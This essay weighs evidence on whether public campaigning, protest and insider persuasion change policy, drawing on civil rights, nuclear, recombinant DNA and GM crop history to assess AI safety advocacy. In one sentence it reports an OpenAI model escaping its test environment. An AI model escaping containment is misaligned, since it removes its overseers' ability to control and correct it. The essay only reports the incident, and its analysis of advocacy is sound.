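Most researchers who study democracies agree that public opinion affects policy, and that it has more effect when people care about the issue. Beginning in 2005, the political scientist Martin Gilens questioned whether everyone has this influence. He collected poll results on 1,779 possible American policies from 1981 to 2002, estimated each one's support among people with low, middle and high incomes, and checked whether it became law within four years. More support from any of these groups made a policy more likely to pass. But on policies where the groups differed by more than ten percentage points, only the views of the affluent seemed to matter. In 2014 he and Benjamin Page wrote that average citizens had "little or no independent influence".

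If so, campaigners would be wasting money on ordinary American voters. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that the result came from leaving out the policies the groups agreed on.

| Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share of such policies that became law |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 35% |
| 50% | 70% | 45% |
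| 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 70% | 50% | 35% |

In the first two rows, where the affluent are keener, 20 points more support from the poor goes with a 10-point higher chance of becoming law. The same is true in the last two rows, where the poor are keener. But across all four rows the connection disappears, and the chance averages 35% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data vanishes or reverses in the whole.

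The example is consistent with lawmakers giving both groups equal weight, if something else, such as business lobbying, gives the policies the affluent prefer a ten-point advantage. It is also consistent with lawmakers ignoring the poor, because the support of the affluent alone predicts every figure in the last column. Enns doesn't claim to know which explanation is right. The preferences of low- and high-income people in Gilens's data have a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match, and Enns concludes that they are too similar for anyone to separate one group's influence from the other's.

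Bashir (2015) stresses in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that Gilens and Page were making a claim about causes. They thought ordinary people got their way only when richer people happened to want the same thing. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that rich and middle-income Americans agree more than 90% of the time and that the rich win only a little more often when they disagree, according to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016).

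In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman accepts Enns's point about method but doubts that it changes the political conclusion much. He argues that people who say the rich rule don't usually mean that nobody else has any influence. Enns replies that many journalists took the finding literally, and that if it were true, it would leave the public with nothing to do.

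Gilens's affluent group wasn't especially rich. It represents people at the 90th income percentile, which in 2022 meant a family income of just over $155,000, about what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. The data can't show how much influence billionaires have, which AI campaigners would most like to know now that some of their opponents are billionaires.

Enns also compared the public as a whole with 43 interest groups. On a common scale, where higher numbers mean a stronger link with policy, public opinion scored 3.11, business groups 2.37 and mass-membership groups 1.11. The gap between the public and business could be due to chance. These are associations, and politicians can lead opinion as well as follow it. But they suggest that changing public opinion can help even when business objects, and that building a large membership organisation may be less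 useful unless it also changes opinion among non-members.

### Does more attention help the majority?

Campaigners who seek broad reach usually assume that lawmakers follow the majority more closely on prominent issues, and some research supports this. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* summarises research by Lax and Phillips, who found that policy in American states matched majority opinion more often on prominent issues. *Who Leads?* cites evidence that the subjects of congressional hearings closely follow what the public considers important.

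Barabas (2016), in *Democracy's Denominator*, examined hundreds of national issues between 1947 and 2000 and found that opinion was mostly unrelated to policy outcomes. On highly salient issues that attracted media attention, the relationship was negative. Trippenbach and colleagues cite this research to show that elites settle the issues the public ignores, and conclude that campaigners should make AI more salient. The result for salient issues weakens the case for that plan. The negative relationship may arise because an issue often stays in the news because Congress is deadlocked over it, so the majority keeps asking for a change that doesn't come.

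Whether public concern changes policy depends on agreement as well as attention. According to The Loop's *Why does public opinion sometimes but not always affect policy making*, politicians have to respond when most people want the same thing. When people care about an issue but disagree, their concern can put it on the agenda, while the governing parties decide what to do about it.

AI has features of both. Most Americans want development to slow down and want companies to meet safety standards, but few have a view on what those standards should be or who should enforce them. If AI became a leading issue, politicians would probably feel they had to pass something, and lobbyists and specialists would still have a lot of influence over what it contained.

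### What protests have achieved

In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, after television had shown police in Birmingham, Alabama, turning dogs and fire hoses on peaceful marchers, 48% did. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) argues that activists caused such shifts by giving news organisations events to cover. Activists held many protests in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news, and chose Selma, Alabama, for voting-rights marches partly because nearby Montgomery had television stations.

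Wasow studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 and found that nonviolent ones increased news coverage of civil rights and speeches about it in Congress, particularly when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%. Protester violence moved public concern towards law and order. In 1968 it probably shifted 1.5–7.9% of white voters to the Republicans, enough to decide the election.

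President Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill in June 1963, while concern about civil rights was high, and Congress passed it the following year. Concern fell almost as quickly as it had risen, so a short burst of attention can be enough to change policy if somebody has a law ready. Leicht's advice to prepare proposals before an issue becomes prominent would be useful even to campaigners who reject his advice to keep quiet.

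It is hard to show that protests cause political change, because people protest most where opinion is already moving. Wasow's estimate for 1968 avoids this problem by using rainfall. Rain keeps people at home whatever their politics, so comparing wet places with dry ones works rather like a randomised experiment. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the same method to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part, and the average rally drew 815.

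The movement was stronger afterwards in places that stayed dry. An increase in attendance equal to 0.1% of the local population raised the Republican vote share in the 2010 elections by 1.9 percentage points. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. As a check, the researchers tested rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008 and found no effect as large.

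They doubt that the rallies worked mainly by showing politicians what voters thought. If the rallies had, the difference between rainy and dry districts should have shrunk as politicians learned more about their voters from other sources, and it didn't. A more likely explanation is that people met at the rallies and then formed local groups that kept recruiting. If so, broad reach brought people to the rallies, and deeper engagement came later.

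In an American congressional district of about 760,000 people, 0.1% is 760 protesters. The March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office drew a couple of hundred people at most, in a region with several districts. The Tea Party also had the support of national organisations and a major party willing to adopt its demands, and AI campaigners have no such party.

Most protests probably achieve much less. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) examined 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects such as guns, immigration and the environment. The protests generated a lot of online activity but hardly changed opinions, votes or legislation. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after the murder of George Floyd, which increased support for the Democrats and led to more legislative activity on race. Gethin and Pons suggest that disruptive protests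 achieve more than orderly marches. One exception is weak evidence for this, especially as those protests were also unusually large and followed a video that horrified people around the world.

The "3.5% rule" holds that no government has survived a campaign against it that involved 3.5% of the population at its peak, which would be about 12 million people in the United States. Some activists believe that reaching this number guarantees success, and Extinction Rebellion, a climate group founded in Britain, built its strategy partly on the rule. Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, objects that the data came from campaigns against dictatorships and occupying armies, not from attempts to change a policy in a democracy.

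Erica Chenoweth, whose research with Maria Stephan produced the 3.5% figure, calls it a description of past movements in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* and warns that reaching it without wider public support does not guarantee success. A movement in Bahrain failed although more than 6% of the population took part. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, so the figure is not a minimum for success.

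Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes more hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support. Transformer points out that even this campaign, which Miller considers very quick, took 20 years to end the trade and about 30 more to end slavery itself.

### Nuclear weapons: scientists, marchers and a film

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of such tests, in milk and children's teeth, which gave parents thousands of miles from any test site a personal reason to object. Campaigners in several countries called for a ban on testing, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of American women left their homes and jobs for a day to demand one.

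In 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. At the conferences that followed, participants spoke in private and as individuals, but many also advised their governments.

This let them work on problems that diplomats had failed to solve. The United States wanted inspectors inside the Soviet Union to check whether underground tremors came from earthquakes or bombs, but Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors instead. In December of that year, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea, but the two governments still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow.

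The nuclear test ban treaty signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It dealt with the fallout that had frightened the public but still allowed underground tests, which the scientists' detectors were meant to catch. This looks like a success for public pressure, although the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev and given them a strong reason to reach some agreement. To win the Senate's approval, Kennedy's administration worked with a citizens' committee that campaigned for the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Underground testing continued for decades, with much less public opposition.

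The freeze movement of the early 1980s had a simple demand, that both superpowers stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched for disarmament in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters backed the freeze in most of the states that held a referendum on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 but voted later that month to fund the new MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze, and in 1984 voters re-elected President Reagan, who opposed it, by a landslide.

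Yet in 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, which went further than a freeze. Protests had given Reagan a reason to appear willing to negotiate, particularly those in Western Europe, where huge crowds opposed new American missiles. But he already disliked nuclear weapons, and the breakthrough came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. Gorbachev had scientific advisers who had spent years talking to Western colleagues, so private contacts deserve some credit too. If any one of these causes had been missing, the result might have been different.

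A famous attempt to change minds about the dangers of nuclear weapons with a single film also came during the freeze years. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. ABC followed it with a studio discussion in which the astronomer Carl Sagan spoke about nuclear winter.

Researchers who surveyed viewers reached different conclusions, partly because they asked about different things. A team at George Washington University polled Americans by telephone just before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views on arms policy. The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found that viewers became more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war and more inclined to do something to prevent one. Trippenbach and colleagues cite this finding as evidence that the film succeeded.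 However, people chose whether to watch, and those who intended to act may not have done so. Many viewers also already supported a freeze, so their policy views may have had little room to change.

Trippenbach and colleagues think the film could work because nuclear destruction wasn't remote from people's experience. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of adults remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. A film about superintelligence can't draw on memories like those.

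The film's most important viewer was Reagan, who had watched it at Camp David in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Some historians think it contributed to his more conciliatory tone the following year. But in the same entry he also mentioned the need for a deterrent, which was already his policy. Even when a campaign's vivid message reaches a president, he may not draw the lesson the campaigners intended.

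### Recombinant DNA: a scientists' meeting and a citizens' board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might create a new disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume.

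They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into guidelines.

Few groups of experts have changed their own field as quickly as the scientists at Asilomar. But the people who wanted the pause could mostly carry it out themselves, hardly any companies stood to lose money, and the government could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants. The leading AI companies, by contrast, have private money, and a pause would cost them a lot of it. The Asilomar participants also kept to the questions they were best placed to answer. They set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and nobody represented the people who lived near the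 laboratories.

When Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky recombinant DNA experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held noisy public hearings, and in July 1976 the city council imposed a temporary halt. It then set up a review board of residents who did not work on recombinant DNA, including a nurse, a businessman and a nun. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides and held a mock trial.

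In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead, with a few precautions beyond the federal ones. The council made the recommendations law the next month. The city's rules covered everyone who used the technique there, while the federal guidelines applied only to publicly funded work. The dispute didn't drive research away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

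This is good evidence for Cathy Rogers's view that specialists underestimate the public. It is much weaker evidence for mass campaigning, because the hearings only created the demand for a decision. The residents who made the decision had far more time and information than a voter or a television viewer. They also faced a manageable question, whether one city should allow certain experiments and under what conditions.

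Several members of Congress proposed national laws in 1977. Many scientists, including some who had supported the original pause, lobbied against the proposals, and none passed. Leicht argues that public attention is more useful for blocking laws than for writing them, but well-connected experts can also be effective at blocking them.

### GM crops: what shoppers and governments did

In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well. But that March, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. In the autumn, shipments of American soya arrived with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers couldn't choose between them.

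Opposition to GM crops grew quickly. Activists pulled up trial crops, newspapers warned of "Frankenstein foods", and by 1999 the big British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products. The European Union approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004. The United States had accepted the same crops with little argument, which suggests that the outcome depended less on the science than on trust in officials and whether people thought they had a choice.

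Supermarkets gave the protesters a form of influence that AI campaigners mostly lack. A shop loses almost nothing by switching to ordinary soya, so a few worried customers can persuade it to. An AI company would give up much more by abandoning its most advanced model, and people can't avoid extinction risk by choosing a different chatbot.

In the summer of 2003 the British government paid for a national debate on genetically modified crops, called GM Nation, which tested both strategies that AI campaigners argue about. Anyone could go to one of more than 600 open meetings or fill in a feedback form, and about 37,000 people returned forms. The organisers worried that mainly committed opponents would turn up, so they also recruited 77 people with no strong involvement in the subject for ten "narrow but deep" groups. Each group met twice, with two weeks in between to look into the subject.

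More than half of the people who returned forms wanted GM crops never to be grown in Britain. The "narrow but deep" groups began with more doubts and fewer firm opinions. As they learned more, they became more willing to accept that GM crops could have some benefits, for example in medicine or for poor countries. But they also became more worried about the risks, and overall their opposition hardened. A separate national survey that summer found only about a third of people opposed GM food, while roughly four in ten were neither for nor against.

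The open meetings therefore made the country look more hostile than it was. But the organisers' other groups showed that deep engagement can make people warier of a technology, even when they hear both sides. This was evidence against the view that opposition came from ignorance, though the groups had only 77 participants and can't show how far the whole public would have moved.

In March 2004 the government refused to allow GM beet and oilseed rape and approved one variety of GM maize, with conditions. The decision closely matched the results of farm trials, in which the beet and rape had been worse for wildlife than ordinary crops and the maize had been better. Ministers could therefore say that they had followed the science, but public opinion had probably influenced the conditions and had certainly influenced the market. Three weeks later the manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the maize because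 it no longer expected to make money from it.

### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped American states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version pressured states by tying the ban to federal broadband funding. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a shorter ban with exceptions, then rejected the compromise. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

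Senators opposed the measure less strongly than the vote count suggests. After the compromise collapsed, they had little reason to defend a measure that was going to lose, and even Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, voted to remove it.

Leicht gives most of the credit to popular opposition on the right, which reached the Senate through Blackburn and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. He thinks PauseAI contributed very little by comparison. His account fits Blackburn's change of mind, but the public wasn't paying much attention to AI rules at the time. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the open letters of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, almost two months after the vote, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

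The opponents who did pay attention were well organised and included Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties and child safety groups. Many of them would have lost powers or laws they already had. Senators could listen to them even without expecting AI to decide an election. So the vote is more an example of elites persuading other elites, with broad public agreement, than of a mass campaign. Advances in AI explain little about the vote, except that they had given states something to regulate.

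The victory also did not settle the larger dispute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Insiders' gains have been no more secure. Among them, Transformer lists a British institute that recruited specialists from leading laboratories to test AI models, and a European law with safety requirements that advocates inside the regulatory bodies favoured. By late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay that law.

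### Calls from inside the companies to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

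Amodei gave details two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

In 2023 no leading laboratory was willing to pause. Public pressure may partly explain why that changed, since opinion of AI had worsened and a company that expects regulation may prefer to help design it. But in the autumn of 2026 voters still ranked AI well below the cost of living, and hardly any of them were asking about automated research. Companies trying mainly to calm the public would more likely have made promises about jobs and children.

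The subject of the appeals suggests that advances in AI mattered more. In 2023, AI systems that could do much of the work of AI research were still only predicted. By 2026, the people signing the letter were working alongside such systems and could see the change before outsiders did. The OpenAI model's escape from its test environment had also given campaigners a real incident to cite.

Even so, people can watch the same advance and draw opposite conclusions. AI safety specialists had spent more than a decade explaining why automated research might be dangerous, and many had taken jobs at the companies, where they probably shaped how their colleagues understood what they were seeing. If so, insider persuasion worked slowly and needed a technical advance before it had much visible effect, much as years of work on fallout and verification needed the Cuban missile crisis. It would also mean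 that Alfour is too quick to dismiss the specialists who went to work for AI companies, though he could fairly reply that some of them helped create the danger they now want to slow down.

Company leaders also have their own interests. A rule that binds every company protects those that slow down from losing out to rivals that don't, and large companies can meet expensive requirements more easily than small ones. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The charge is more plausible for outside testing, which newcomers might struggle to afford, than for a waiting period, which would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models.

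So far the appeals have changed what company leaders say in public, but not the law. Amodei's plan would need Congress to act, and public opinion may matter more to Congress than it did to the engineers who signed the letter. Researchers could ask those engineers when and why they changed their minds. If most name something they saw a model do, campaigners might do better to publicise such evidence than to refine their arguments.

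## Does publicity divide the public or discredit moderates?

Publicity can also harm a cause. Critics of mass campaigns on AI fear that they will split voters along party lines, that protesters will discredit the specialists who advise governments, and that opponents will dismiss genuine public concern as astroturfing. Studies of other subjects give some support to the fear of division. Moderate groups seem to gain a little from radical ones or lose nothing, at least while people can tell the two apart. There is much less evidence on astroturfing.

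### Balanced information can divide people

In late 2006, more than 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. Of the few who knew something about it, 81% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. Some researchers inferred that people would come to like nanotechnology as they learned about it. Braman, Kahan and colleagues tested that idea on about 1,850 people in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008).

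About 1,500 of them read only a short neutral definition. The other 350 also read a paragraph on benefits, such as cheaper energy and new treatments for disease, and one on risks, such as materials that might harm people who breathe them in. Everyone then rated the benefits against the risks on a four-point scale, where higher numbers favoured the benefits. The researchers had also sorted people by worldview. In their terms, individualists dislike restraints on markets, communitarians distrust unchecked self-interest, hierarchs respect established authority and egalitarians resent inequality.

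| Worldview | Average after the definition only | Average after benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The overall average hardly changed because the information pushed people in opposite directions. Hierarchical individualists were 0.08 points less favourable than egalitarian communitarians among those who read only the definition, but 0.24 points more favourable among those who read both paragraphs. This shift of 0.32 points is about a tenth of the scale's length.

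People who already knew about nanotechnology were also less worried than others about mad cow disease and private gun ownership. Reading about nanotechnology could hardly have caused that. They probably liked nanotechnology because of values they already held, and those values may also have led them to read about it.

These differences are small, and dividing the 350 readers by worldview left few in each group. Liberals and conservatives also moved apart, but the change in the gap between Democrats and Republicans wasn't statistically significant, so a technology can divide people by their values before it divides them by party.

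The researchers published a shorter account in 2009 as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*. Their result is also awkward for supporters of deep engagement, because people took opposite lessons from a balanced text, although reading two paragraphs involves little engagement. Braman and colleagues expected more division in ordinary life, where people choose news that suits them, but thought communicators could reduce it by presenting the same facts in ways that appeal to people with different values. An AI campaign could, for instance, tell individualists about companies that put other people's lives at risk without permission, and tell egalitarians about the concentration of power.

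### Who delivers the warning

Climate change shows how a scientific warning can become a party issue. Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, compared nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 with an automated analysis of news coverage. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with what party leaders, especially Democrats, said in the news. An experiment with 3,000 Americans gave more direct evidence that such cues affect opinion.

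An essay from The Breakthrough Institute argues that Republicans heard plenty about the dangers of climate change, but overwhelmingly from politicians whose views they already opposed. On this account, many Republicans rejected the warning because of who was giving it. Polling alone can't show whether this is right, since Democrats may also have spoken up more when they saw Republicans turning away.

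If Merkley and Stecula are right, AI campaigners should worry more about who delivers their message than about how many people hear it. The Future of Life Institute seems to understand this. Its head of communications boasted to The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI had put Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck on the same side as Bernie Sanders and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. But campaigners can't stop one party's politicians from adopting the cause so loudly that the other party's supporters lose interest.

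### Whether AI has become a party issue

Most Democrats and most Republicans want AI regulated, but the gap between them depends heavily on the question. They hardly differ on the specific rules in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) but differ enormously on President Trump's record in *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters. The other figures below come from Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) and a 2025 Pew survey that Tech Brew (2025) reported.

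| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release (Tech.co) | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Don't build AI until people can control it (Tech.co) | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Guarantee an off switch (Tech.co) | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Put protecting the public first (Fox News) | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Put safety before innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
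| Trust the government to regulate AI well (Tech Brew) | 36% | 54% | 18 |
| Think the government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | 86% | 18% | 68 |

The gap grows when a question involves the government's performance. Some Republicans may want stricter rules but hesitate to tell a pollster that a Republican administration has done too little. But not all Republicans are defending its record, since 42% weren't sure what they thought of Trump's AI policy, slightly more than the 40% who approved of it.

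Even the larger gaps between the parties are modest by American standards. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have handled eight subjects better than Trump. On AI regulation, Democrats were 65 points more likely than Republicans to think so, the smallest gap of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. In a 2025 survey described in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, majorities of both parties believed AI would threaten humanity's future (60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans).

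Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) described a New York Times/Siena poll that gave Republicans a small lead on handling the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant lead for Democrats.

There are some signs of division, however. In June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later Pew found a gap of seven points, though chance may explain part of the change. Views of AI companies have diverged more. The Washington Times (2026) reports that supporters of both parties viewed them similarly in 2024, but that by May 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them and Republicans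 liked them more than before.

The most troublesome split for people who want a worldwide halt is over how to deal with other countries. Fox News found that about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other governments, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents disagreed about whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead of China.

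None of these polls shows that safety campaigns caused the division. The Trump administration has promoted AI and removed rules on it since 2025, which is probably a much stronger cue to party supporters than any campaign video. Donations may be dividing officials faster than voters. Merve Hickok, president of the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that donations to the opposing camps had polarised the field, so that policymakers now either support AI safety or resist it. Voters may divide in the same way if they take their cues from party leaders.

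### What radical groups do for moderate ones

A radical group can make its moderate allies look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole cause look unreasonable. Researchers call either result a radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 people, that tested for it.

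In the experiment on animal rights, participants read about one invented group and then about a moderate one, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately. The group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and poured animal blood over delivery trucks. The climate experiment had the same design, but its radical activists damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

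Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the climate one. Both effects were about d = 0.14. People in the climate experiment also became more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events. But the tactics considerably reduced support for the radicals themselves. In the animal experiment, support for them was 2.99 when they used radical tactics and 3.94 when they marched peacefully.

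Radical aims, as distinct from tactics, made no detectable difference to support for the moderates in either experiment. This finding is the most relevant to AI, because MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt is radical, while books, films and peaceful marches are ordinary ways of campaigning. The experiments give little reason to think that calling for a halt will make compulsory safety tests look moderate, as campaigners might hope, or extreme, as specialists might fear.

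Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the effect around a real protest. In November 2022, activists from the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto its overhead gantries. In surveys organised by Social Change Lab, the polling company YouGov questioned the same 1,415 people before and after the protest. The share who supported the goals of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. Support also tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

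The Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protests, presents this as two million extra supporters for Friends of the Earth in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The surveys don't justify that figure, because a United Nations climate conference took place during the same fortnight and there was no comparison group that missed both events. People who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the conference and the protest.

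Social Change Lab answers that the conference should then have produced a link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for climate policies, but the surveys found none. This reply is fair but not conclusive. Asking about both groups in the same survey may also have sharpened the contrast between them.

The surveys also contained a weak sign of polarisation. As people became aware of Just Stop Oil, those who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth tended to support climate policies more, while those who didn't identify with it tended to support them less. When the researchers looked only at changes over the fortnight, chance could explain the pattern.

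Other studies have found worse effects on the wider cause. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, actions such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure made people less willing to join the movement and less supportive of measures such as a carbon tax, and did not benefit a moderate group. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments, on subjects including animal rights and abortion, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. Willer and Feinberg also ran these experiments, with a colleague.

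By contrast, Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, that found damage to the activists' standing but none to the climate movement. So the studies all found that extreme tactics make the people who use them less popular, but their findings differ on whether the cause suffers.

### Are AI safety groups separate enough?

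Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain most when they openly distance themselves from the radicals. They expect the gain to shrink, and perhaps turn into a loss, if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one. The gain may also depend on timing. Their participants read about both groups within minutes, which makes a contrast easy to see. Someone who hears about a moderate group months after a disruptive protest may carry over the bad impression.

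Whether radicals help or discredit moderates may also depend on how strong the radicals are. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on groups as different as Hamas and the Industrial Workers of the World (a radical labour union), argues that weak radical groups tend to help a movement's centre while strong ones damage its credibility. AI protesters are weak, at least in numbers.

AI safety groups are poorly separated from one another. Soares and Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, both spoke at the March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office. Transformer reports that Michaël Trazzi, who organised the protest, had been a Frame fellow. Dustin Moskovitz, a major donor to MIRI, was also an early investor in Anthropic, so he has funded both work on advanced AI and a campaign to stop it.

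Leicht thinks these shared funders make it very unlikely that moderates will seem distinct enough to benefit. He points to the damage to AI safety after the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and large donor to effective altruism, though his fraud had nothing to do with AI. Few voters know or care who funds a think tank, but officials and industry lobbyists do look, and Leicht reports that senior people in the Trump administration watch where AI safety money goes. The danger to moderates is therefore mainly in the briefings and private meetings they depend on. Social Change Lab also cautions that the benefit it found may be limited to large movements, where people can easily tell radicals from moderates.

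The attack on Sam Altman's home gave opponents a chance to connect moderate groups with radical ones. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer, he had written online about extinction risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

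The Center for AI Safety has also had to distance itself from violent language. It parted with John Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people who learned of the danger would reasonably want to shut the work down.

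Distancing of this kind should help if Simpson and colleagues are right, but there is no good measure of whether it did. Their experiments also don't support the use of violence. They tested people's reactions to a few paragraphs about invented groups, whereas Wasow found that real violence by protesters in the 1960s increased white voters' support for law and order.

Some campaigners reply that violence is a reason to organise. Transformer argues that politics gives angry people a more structured outlet, and that decades of warnings about climate change haven't led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is loose, because nobody knows how much violence there would have been without a climate movement. And the man arrested in San Francisco had already found an organised group, though only its chat server. But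 keeping quiet wouldn't remove the anger, since many of the people who cheered the attack online seemed to have no connection with AI safety.

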